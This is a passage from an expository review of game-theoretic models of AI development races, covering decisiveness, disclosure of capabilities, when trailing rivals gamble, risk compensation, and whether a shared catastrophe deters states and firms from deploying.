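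Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of complete ignorance in 2013 by saying that AI groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it. Developers have since learned much more about this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model of competing AI firms, makes the more current assumption that rivals can see a firm's capabilities only some time after the firm has achieved them internally, which places it between the private and public cases.

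### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), called this assumption extreme, along with the assumption that only the winner's system can cause harm. The published version by Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxes both assumptions for a race between two states.

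They introduce decisiveness, written k here, which measures how reliably a lead leads to victory. If one side's score is higher by L, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−kL))

With k = 0, the race is a coin toss. With k = 5, a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time, and with k = 50 it wins more than 99 percent of the time. As k grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. The 2022 draft suggests that AI races are more decisive if progress comes from running known methods with more computing power, and less decisive if researchers still have to find the right algorithm among many.

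Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting back on safety does more to improve a developer's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that this always holds when neither side knows the other's capability, unless the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply as decisiveness (k) increases, then declines slightly once k exceeds about 20.

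Decisiveness also affects whether public or private capabilities are more dangerous. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and m = 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous only if k is above about 6. When both capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from near-equal rivals, because a small cut in safety would be enough for either to win a decisive race. Once luck can outweigh small leads, such a cut helps much less, and both sides become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak competitors, who keep cutting corners because they don't know how far behind they are, and who win more often when luck matters more.

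The boundary at k = 6 isn't general, because a different range of capabilities could move it considerably. At k = 6 the race is already fairly decisive, since the leader wins 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95 percent with a lead of 0.5. The simulation also uses values at which the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 49.5 percent, whether capabilities are private or public. More generally, publishing capabilities is most useful early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and most dangerous near the end of a close race.

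The second change lets the loser's system contribute to the risk. This makes both sides less careful, because each side's precautions slow only that side, while part of the benefit goes to its rival. In the decisive race with e = 1 and m = 1.5, where neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, the risk rises from 25 to 62.5 percent if the two sides' precautions count equally. The loser is also likely to be the weaker side, which tends to cut back more on safety. Similarly, a state that is very concerned about a disaster chooses less safety against a less concerned rival than against one that shares its concern.

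Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information affects a race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles without offering proof, hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the government built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, publicly revealed a small Soviet lead. The United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build more missiles without taking fewer precautions with each.

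Researchers have used the atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published key results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it increased funding enormously. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the project later went ahead with its first test after the team's calculations showed that this was improbable. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and this case doesn't allow their effects to be separated.

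### When a developer chooses what to reveal

In both models, the teams cannot control what their rivals know. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders reduce the danger, but a competitor may also infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards, though Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

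Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from a faster rival, so they report dangerous findings less often. In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28 percent. These warnings make the rival speed up 61 percent of the time, but they still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. With a larger reward for reporting, both groups publish more, but the rival then speeds up after every warning and the overall risk rises.

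If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory has no reason to issue a warning that makes such an accident more likely. Warnings can increase the risk if they bring the laboratory publicity or a subsidy, or if it ignores harm to outsiders. A confidential channel to defenders works better than a larger reward. When Ding adds one to the example, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. A laboratory can therefore keep information from competitors while sharing it with the people who can fix a problem. The 2013 model cannot distinguish between these two audiences.

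### Limits of the 2013 model

The percentages depend heavily on m, which nobody has measured. With two teams, e = 1 and m = 10, the three risks are 0, 1 and 10 percent. The results about what raises or lowers the risk are more useful than any single figure. In the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues make their recommendations conditional on those results holding in more realistic models.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only the final safety levels. A real developer could restore its precautions after a frightening test result, or cut them further after falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has people choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds,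 which allows for such reactions.

The model also gives no team the option to wait. A team can be slow and careful, but some team always wins and uses its AI, even if the winner has taken no precautions and disaster is certain. The model can therefore explain why a release is less safe than its developer would like, but it can't show whether the developer would rather release nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws on the same work but gives each of two states the option to pause.

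Finally, the model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (e above 1). Raising e would not be enough to represent them. When capabilities are public and e = 1, the trailing team has already given up every precaution, so it cannot gain speed by cutting more. The model also assumes that only the winner uses its AI, so a team that fell too far behind could not cause a disaster even if it preferred one to defeat. In reality, such a team could release whatever AI it had.

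## When does the trailing side gamble, and when does it hold back?

In the preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues, the two states can wait and learn before deploying, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. The trailing side's choice then depends on how much it minds losing and how well its current technology works.

### How the model works

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In each period, both states simultaneously decide whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can build only a basic version of the technology, while a state at level 2 can also build an advanced one. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, set at 25 percent in the main example.

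The risk of disaster depends on how far a state's knowledge exceeds the version it deploys. The strongest version a state can build carries the full risk, written d here. The basic version is therefore more dangerous when the trailing side deploys it than when the leader does, because the leader understands it better. With the draft's values, a single deployment has these possible results:

| Who deploys which version | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
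|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, advanced version | d | 5% | 95% − d |
| Level 2, basic version | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Level 1, basic version | d | 50% | 50% − d |

The reward for waiting is the chance to reach level 3, where a state can no longer fail or cause a disaster. A state at level 3 deploys and wins, unless its rival reaches level 3 at the same time and wins a coin toss. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, and the other matters only if the first fails harmlessly. Versions of equal power take effect in random order. If every deployed version fails harmlessly, the race continues. The payoffs are again 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

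### What the leader and the trailing side do

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the trailing side is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. Both sides deploy the strongest version they can build if d is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent the trailing side holds back, and above 20 percent the leader waits as well. The draft plots the same race at an enmity of 0.6. Solving the model with the draft's values gives thresholds of about 31 and 34 percent for that case. It also gives the total risks in the last column.

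| Enmity | Full risk (d) | Leader | Trailing side | Both, if the trailing side catches up | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5–17% | Advanced | Basic | Advanced | 5–18% |
| 0.3 | 17–20% | Basic | Waits | Advanced | 9–10% |
| 0.3 | Above 20% | Waits | Waits | Basic | 4% |
| 0.6 | 5–31% | Advanced | Basic | Advanced | 5–33% |
| 0.6 | 31–34% | Basic | Waits | Advanced | 11–12% |
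| 0.6 | Above 34% | Basic | Waits | Basic | 8% |

The trailing side's limit of 17 percent is close to the 15 percent that the last-resort condition would give for the same enmity and chance of harmless failure. Waiting gives the trailing side some hope of catching up, which should make it more careful. But waiting is also dangerous, both because the leader may cause a disaster in the meantime and because both sides will deploy the advanced version if the trailing side does catch up. At an enmity of 0.3, the danger of waiting slightly outweighs the hope of catching up.

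The leader's choice depends heavily on what it expects the trailing side to do. At a full risk of 16 percent, if the rival holds back, the leader expects a payoff of −0.11 from the basic version and −0.17 from the advanced one, so it chooses the basic version. If the rival is about to deploy, the payoffs are −0.27 and −0.18. The leader then preempts the rival with the advanced version, which takes effect first and will probably end the race before the rival's system can do harm. When d passes 17 percent and the trailing side holds back, the leader has nothing to preempt, and the total risk falls by half.

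Above 20 percent, tied rivals would deploy only the basic version, so the leader has less to fear from its rival catching up and waits in order to keep learning. The preference is narrow, with a payoff of −0.096 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying the basic version. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader continues to deploy the basic version however dangerous the advanced one is.

Higher enmity also raises the worst total risk, from 18 to 33 percent. Stafford and colleagues found that greater enmity never lowers the risk. Most of the model's other quantities can raise or lower it.

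### Why a safer technology can raise the total risk

Risk compensation means taking more chances with a technology because it has become safer. In the example with enmity of 0.3, reducing the full risk from 22 to 16 percent makes each deployment of a state's strongest version safer. But neither side deploys its strongest version at 22 percent, while both do at 16 percent, so the total risk rises from 4 to 17 percent.

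The mechanism is clearest when both states are at level 2. If both deploy the basic version, each expects a payoff of −0.224. A state that switched to the advanced version alone would expect −0.234 at a full risk of 22 percent, so it has no reason to switch. At 20 percent it would expect −0.214, so it switches. Its rival does the same, and both end up with about −0.33. The reduction in full risk thus raises the total risk of disaster in this tied race from 9 to 21 percent and leaves both states worse off by their own standards. It turns their choice between the two versions from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

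Risk compensation stops once the technology is so safe that both sides already deploy their strongest versions at every stage. In the example, this happens when the risk falls below 17 percent at an enmity of 0.3, and below about 31 percent at 0.6. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because neither side can respond by deploying a stronger version. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals than between very hostile ones.

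At that point, however, the total is still higher than it was when the advanced version was too dangerous to use. At an enmity of 0.6, the full risk has to fall below 8 percent before the total returns to that earlier level. At 0.3, the total never gets back to 4 percent, even if the full risk falls to the 5 percent that the leader's basic version carries.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade them that the weapons are safe enough. In their draft, they suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. The model strongly supports the second suggestion. If research halved the basic version's risk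 from 5 to 2.5 percent, tied rivals facing a full risk of 20 percent could settle on the basic version, and the total risk would drop from 21 to 4 percent.

The jumps are sudden partly because a state has only two versions to choose from. With many versions in between, rivals would probably change their behaviour more gradually. The result doesn't apply to safety work that makes deployment slower or more restricted without making a dangerous version more attractive.

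### When a close race is safer

Stafford and colleagues found that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than an even one when enmity is high and the trailing side's technology, though inferior, gives it a reasonable chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, rivals are most reckless when they are level, provided capabilities are public.

A second set of values in the draft shows the pattern clearly. Knowledge now advances slowly, with a 1 percent chance of moving up a level each period. The full risk is 11 percent, and the risk from a version one step below a state's knowledge is 1 percent. With enmity set at 0.9, the table shows a trailing side as it improves. The total risks again come from solving the model.

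| State of the trailing side | Disaster per attempt | Victory per attempt | What it does | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, with very weak technology | 11% | 1% | Waits | 8% |
| Behind, with somewhat better technology | 11% | 3% | Deploys | 41% |
| Level with the leader | 1% | 13% | Deploys the basic version | 7% |

With a 1 percent chance of victory, the trailing side would be 11 times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, so it holds back even at this level of enmity. With a 3 percent chance, it takes the gamble. Most attempts fail harmlessly, so it keeps trying, and the total risk of disaster rises to 41 percent. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a risk of 1 percent per attempt, so it has no reason to accept 11 percent.

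A trailing side with the 3 percent chance starts to gamble when enmity passes about 0.79, almost exactly the limit from the last-resort condition. That condition assumes that a state that waits will almost certainly lose, which is true here because learning is so slow.

At an enmity of 0.5, the trailing side holds back, and the total risk is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up. In other cases, a close race is clearly worse. With the first set of values (an enmity of 0.3 and a full risk of 25 percent), the total risk is 4 percent while one side leads and 9 percent once they are level. Both sides wait while there is a gap and deploy the basic version when it closes. So whether closing the gap helps depends on whether the trailing side was gambling beforehand.

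For the same reason, Stafford and colleagues are cautious about advising other countries to help one side. Helping a desperate trailing side catch up could make it more careful, and so could helping the leader get so far ahead that the trailing side gives up. But help that turns a hopeless competitor into a capable one would move it from the first row of the table to the second. They think reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

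The comparison still holds in extensions of the model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or where even the highest level of knowledge leaves some risk. With three states, a three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the trailing technology works fairly well, while a single leader is safest if enmity is low or the trailing technology works poorly. Between these cases, two leaders and one trailing state can be safest.

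Stafford and colleagues' finding that a close race is safer depends, though, on the assumption that a state that catches up also learns how to use its technology safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not make this assumption. Any state that races in its model runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, whatever its position, and rivals at near-parity are the most likely to race. In one case, the leader pauses and the trailing side races for a small chance of overtaking it. The strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has the trailing firm race while the leader pauses. Catching up does not bring safety knowledge in either case.

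The better assumption for AI probably depends on how the trailing side catches up. A developer that does its own research will probably learn about its system's faults along the way, but one that steals a rival's model or buys more computing power may gain the capability without that knowledge. In that case, the advantage of a close race disappears.

### What economists found about followers

Economists studying patent races reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a competitor who falls behind tends to stop trying. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race to a finishing line for an indivisible prize and shows that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds technological uncertainty and finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises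 as the gap narrows.

Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, explains this "discouragement effect" with a contest made up of several battles. Suppose player A needs one more victory to win a prize worth 1 and player B needs two. Each player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the total effort. If B wins the next battle, the two are level, and each can then expect a net gain of only a quarter, because their combined effort in the final battle will equal half the prize's value. A therefore has three quarters of the prize at stake in the next battle (1 minus 0.25), while B has only a quarter. As a result, B puts in a third as much effort as A and wins the battle one time in four.

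In the economists' models, a follower saves money by giving up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, knowledge grows at a fixed rate and research costs nothing, so a trailing side that "gives up" keeps learning and only declines to deploy what it has. Real AI research is expensive, so a trailing developer could also be discouraged from research, as in the economists' models. But Stafford and colleagues point out that a state that finds the race too costly to sustain might instead deploy early to end it, though they expect this to be rare. Konrad adds that discouragement is weaker when individual battles within a contest carry their own prizes. An AI company that can sell each model along the way has a reason to stay in a race it will probably lose.

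A follower chooses how to compete as well as how hard to try. It can take a steady approach or a high-variance one, whose results may be much better or much worse than average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader chooses the steady technology and the follower the risky one. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modeled two players who can change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement, and who earn more the further ahead they are, within fixed limits. In this model, patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. A follower near the lower limit has little left to lose, so bad luck would reduce its earnings less than good luck would raise them.

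Cabral and Anderson also identified a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, and as a result a dominant player soon emerges. A close race can therefore be the riskiest stage even when nobody can cause a disaster.

Unlike their players, those in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) can leave the race, and staying in is costly. A follower takes the risky option however poor its average return, because its only reason to stay is the hope of a lucky jump. It drops out once it falls too far behind, but if the prize is larger relative to the cost of staying, it keeps gambling from further behind. The leader normally plays safe. If the risky option is slightly better on average, though, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to dropping out, to push it out of the race.

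Liu's follower and the trailing side in the model by Stafford and colleagues both gamble when moderately behind and give up when far behind, but for different reasons. Liu's follower leaves to save the cost of competing, and its failed gambles harm only itself. The trailing state in the other model is deterred by the chance of a disaster that it would suffer too. A developer that ignored this chance, or thought it negligible, would behave like Liu's follower and gamble on very poor odds. The economic models therefore support the claim that trailing competitors are drawn to risky strategies, as does an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. But the economic models can't show how much danger to everyone a competitor would accept.

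### How much depends on the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues report only the equilibrium with the lowest risk, but the same race often has worse ones. At an enmity of 0.3 and a full risk of 18 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing side holds back and the leader deploys the basic version, for a total risk of 9 percent. In another, both deploy their strongest versions and the total risk is 19 percent. For tied rivals at a full risk of 25 percent, the total is either 9 or 26 percent, depending on whether each expects the other to be careful. Restraint therefore becomes possible at the thresholds of 17 and 20 percent, but rivals who distrust each other may still race when the full risk is well above them.

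Risk compensation also depends on which equilibrium the rivals reach. For tied rivals in the main example, deploying the advanced version is an equilibrium at every level of full risk. If they always deployed it, making it safer would always reduce the danger. Safety research can backfire only where rivals have been holding back. The warning therefore applies least to the most distrustful races, where researchers might worry most about helping a reckless state.

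The model also assumes that each state sees the other's progress. In the race with an 18 percent full risk, the leader deploys the basic version if it expects the trailing side to wait. If it thought the trailing side about as likely to deploy as to wait, it would do better with the advanced version. A leader that cannot see its rival's progress may therefore take more risk than it would in the lowest-risk equilibrium. But openness is also dangerous, because rivals who can see each other's work can copy it. Stafford and colleagues warn that this could turn trailing states that had no chance of winning into capable competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for hidden progress, but the states in their model cannot wait, so their results don't settle which effect is larger here.

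Finally, the finding that a hopeless competitor gives up depends on the assumption that both states prefer defeat to a disaster (enmity, e, is below 1). If enmity were 1, as it is for Miller's dying person, even the trailing side with a 1 percent chance of victory and an 11 percent risk of disaster would deploy, and having weak technology would do little to stop a state from gambling.

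## Does the threat of a shared catastrophe make rivals wait?

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a dangerous enough technology made both states hold back. Nuclear deterrence rests on the same intuition, that sensible rivals wait when a mistake could destroy them all. The finance researcher David Tan argues that this intuition fails once a race is under way, because the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on when a developer deploys. Other researchers use very similar payoffs and find that a large enough danger does restrain both sides. They differ from Tan mainly in what they assume a developer expects its rival to do.

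### How dangerous AI has to be

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains the simplest model. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence. A side that builds one loses control of it with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system affects the outcome. If neither builds, neither side gains or loses anything.

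| What sides A and B do | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 |
| A builds, B waits | (1 − q)W − qD |
| A waits, B builds | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Both build | −qD |

If B waits, A does better by waiting too when (1 − q)W − qD is below 0, which rearranges to

q > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

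If B builds, A's payoff is −qD if it also builds and −qD − (1 − q)W if it waits. Both payoffs include −qD because B has already exposed A to the risk. A therefore does better by building unless disaster is certain.

On the enmity scale used earlier, these payoffs give e = 2W/(W + D), so the threshold is e/2. That is also the risk a developer would accept under the last-resort condition if it had a 50 percent chance of avoiding defeat and no release failed harmlessly. The two values are equal because mutual waiting leaves A halfway between winning and losing.

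The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A side that waits cannot retaliate, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In the essay's model, the threshold is that high only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash also worries that a rival might build in secret. The model supports this concern, because side A would then wish it had built a superintelligence too.

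Above the threshold, each side still needs some assurance that the other will wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is better for A when p is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). With D = 9W, A has to be 90 percent sure that B will wait if the risk is 11 percent, 63 percent sure if it is 15 percent, and 44 percent sure if it is 20 percent. Greater danger therefore makes waiting easier even for rivals who don't fully trust each other. The loss from defeat doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how sure A has to be. If that loss were 3W instead of W, the confidence A needs at a 15 percent risk would rise from 63 to 77 percent.

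The ratio of D to W is much harder to estimate than the essay suggests. The essay calls nine conservative because a disaster probably means extinction, and it notes that the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more. Bostrom's calculation for a person with 40 years left implies a very different ratio and a threshold of 97 percent. When a reader raised the prospect of much longer lives in the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author replied that company heads may well consider it, though most government officials do not. The same race could therefore be a stag hunt for governments and a prisoner's dilemma for company heads.

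### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, so restraint here means keeping to the baseline speed rather than stopping development.

The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the first country's expected payoffs are:

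| Country 1's choice | Country 2 at baseline speed | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by 2 whatever the other does. In general the improvement is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the other country is going slowly, accelerating also brings the cost c. If the other is already accelerating, both countries pay c anyway. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

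(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, when c is larger. Accelerating against an accelerating rival is always best, as in the essay.

Abraham and colleagues then let the game continue over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with some probability, written h here, and until it does the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose first that each country picks one speed and keeps it. Going slowly together is then an equilibrium when

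(h/(1 − h)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R − T

where R is the interim return when both go slowly and T is the return from accelerating alone. If h is 10 percent and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 a round, perhaps from selling better products, c has to exceed 6.5 in the example before restraint is stable. In the one-round game it had to exceed only 2. Commercial rewards along the way can thus keep a race going even when the final prize would not justify the danger.

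The result changes greatly if countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both go slowly until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The country that accelerates first gains an advantage for one round, then loses it but still faces the shared danger. If interim returns are the same whether both go slowly or both accelerate, c has to exceed only 0.65 for restraint to be stable, a tenth of the earlier threshold. This holds only if each country notices at once when the other speeds up. Abraham and colleagues therefore place the most emphasis on ways for the United States and China to verify each other's conduct.

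The model assumes that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two. It also assumes that both countries bear the full cost c even when the slower country wins, so a careful winner prevents none of that cost. The paper lists the first assumption as a limitation, and it matters a great deal.

### Why the catastrophe cancels in Tan's model

According to standard investment theory, a firm should delay a costly, irreversible step when the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, an early version of his paper, Tan set out to explain why the United States and China were accelerating instead, although both acknowledged that AGI could fail catastrophically. The revised version of May 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), considers two developers who could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other becomes the follower and never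 deploys.

A working system is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower receives a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D. Their payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer wants to be first whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs contain the expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it drops out of the comparison. The two are equal at what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

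V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in it. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A developer that waits is still exposed to its rival's system, so waiting gives it no protection.

The leader's own expected payoff is positive only above a second value, the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

The "suicide region" lies between the two. There, a developer expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose even more if its rival deploys. Take a deployment cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety and no share for the follower:

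| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival threshold | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Leader's payoff at V = 20 | −14 | −34 |
| Follower's payoff at V = 20 | −20 | −40 |

At V = 20, leading is better than following by 6 in both columns, so doubling the size of the catastrophe does not delay deployment. It does widen the suicide region from 25 to 50, because a larger prize is needed to make deployment worth the risk. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the condition for the region to exist: (1 − π)D must exceed IS/(1 − 2S). When the follower gets nothing, any risk of catastrophe is enough to create the region.

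A larger catastrophe can even lead a developer to deploy sooner. If a developer believes its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's only 75 percent, deploying first seems to reduce the danger. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium". In this example, the premium lowers the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 6.25 when D, the harm from the catastrophe, is 100, and to zero when D is 200.

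### What a developer expects its rival to do

Tan's model calculates the follower's payoff by assuming that if one developer waits, the other deploys immediately. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default.

The missing outcome is easy to add. Suppose that mutual waiting is worth 0 and that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy. With D = 100, Tan's payoffs then produce four different situations:

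| Value of the system (V) | Best choices |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait, whatever the rival does |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Wait if the rival waits, deploy if it deploys (stag hunt) |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Deploy in either case, though both would prefer mutual waiting (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 62.5 | Deploy in either case, and both benefit |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt. Increasing D widens this range by turning prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. Tan interprets this as widening the conditions in which rivals rush to deploy at an expected loss, but the algebra also supports interpreting it as widening the conditions in which an agreement to wait would hold if each side trusted the other.

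Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a side that waits gets a payoff of zero because its opponent does not strike. The harm from war therefore still affects the decision and deters a first strike. If an AI developer could likewise expect its rival to hold back, the harm from a catastrophe would still affect its decision too.

The economic models of preemption that Tan builds on offer a better argument for expecting a rush. Suppose both developers know that V will rise steadily to 40 while the danger stays the same. At 40, deploying brings an expected gain of 2, so either would deploy even if the other were waiting. A developer that foresees this expects to end up as the follower, with −20, so it would rather deploy slightly earlier, at V = 37, and accept an expected loss of 0.4. Its rival can foresee that too and deploy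 earlier still. The same reasoning repeats until V is down to 12.5, so an agreement that would hold today collapses because both sides expect it to fail later.

This unravelling happens only if rivals can predict when deployment will become attractive. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, waiting can survive because nobody knows when the other side will make its next advance. The prize, V, must also be able to grow large enough. If V could never exceed 60, a catastrophe with a loss of 200 would raise the survival threshold to 62.5, which V could not reach, and the unravelling would never start. The size of the catastrophe therefore does matter when the prize is capped.

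A developer's reason to wait also depends on whether a rival that deploys later would deploy more safely. Tan compares leading now with following now, at the same level of safety. If the rival instead took longer and reached 85 percent safety, up from 80 percent today, Tan's formula for unequal safety would put the preemption threshold at 18.75 when D is 100 and at 25 when D is 200. A developer can therefore have reason to wait even if it is certain that its rival will eventually deploy.

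A developer can also influence how its rival behaves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer's fear that its rival will race would be partly self-fulfilling. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other, and a high enough hazard rules out permanent racing.

### When each deployment adds its own risk

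The essay, the RAND report and Tan's paper all assume that a developer adds no danger by racing against a rival that is already racing. In the essay, the first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one, so a developer that joins the race may replace its rival's system with its own but does not add a second one.

Suppose instead that both systems go into use and that each can cause a disaster, independently, with probability q. If A waits while B builds, the risk is q. If A builds as well, it rises to 2q − q². Using the essay's other payoffs, A's extra expected loss from disaster is q(1 − q)D, while its gain from competing for the prize is (1 − q)W. Waiting is better when

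q > W/D

With D = 9W, this is about 11 percent. Above that level, A should wait even if B is certain to build. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, because A's decision changes its probability.

The two assumptions are extremes. More generally, let the second system carry a fraction a of the first one's risk. Waiting against a builder is then best when q exceeds W/(aD). For D = 9W, the best choices are:

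| Risk from the second system, relative to the first | Build whatever the rival does | Match the rival | Wait whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | q below 10% | q above 10% | Never |
| Half (a = 0.5) | q below 10% | 10–22% | Above 22% |
| The same (a = 1) | q below 10% | 10–11% | Above 11% |

A comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same qualification, that waiting can become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk if a loser's AI can also cause doom. Tan's result changes similarly. If the rival in his example will deploy its own 80 percent safe system regardless, deploying first raises the total risk of catastrophe from 20 to 36 percent. The preemption threshold then rises from 12.5 to about 41 when D is 100, and to about 66 when D is 200.

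This is compatible with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that rivals become less careful when the loser's system can also do harm. Both sides in their model always deploy, so neither can remove its own contribution to the danger by waiting.

How much risk a second AI system adds depends on what kind of system it is. Today's companies sell competing models side by side, so each launch can bring its own dangers. A superintelligence that gave its owner control over all rivals would be closer to Tan's case. Even without such control, a second system may add little risk if both were built with similar methods and share the same hidden fault, since a disaster from one would then usually mean a disaster from the other. Tan's cancellation is therefore most plausible for a single decisive system, and much less plausible for the ordinary commercial releases that lead up to it.

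*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes another way a large danger can restrain a state whose rival is racing. In the paper's model, a state that "pauses" takes every precaution and slows down, but it can still win, and if it does, its system avoids the 15 percent risk of catastrophe that comes with racing. A state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18 percent of the time when the two are equally capable, the contest is winner-takes-all, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings.

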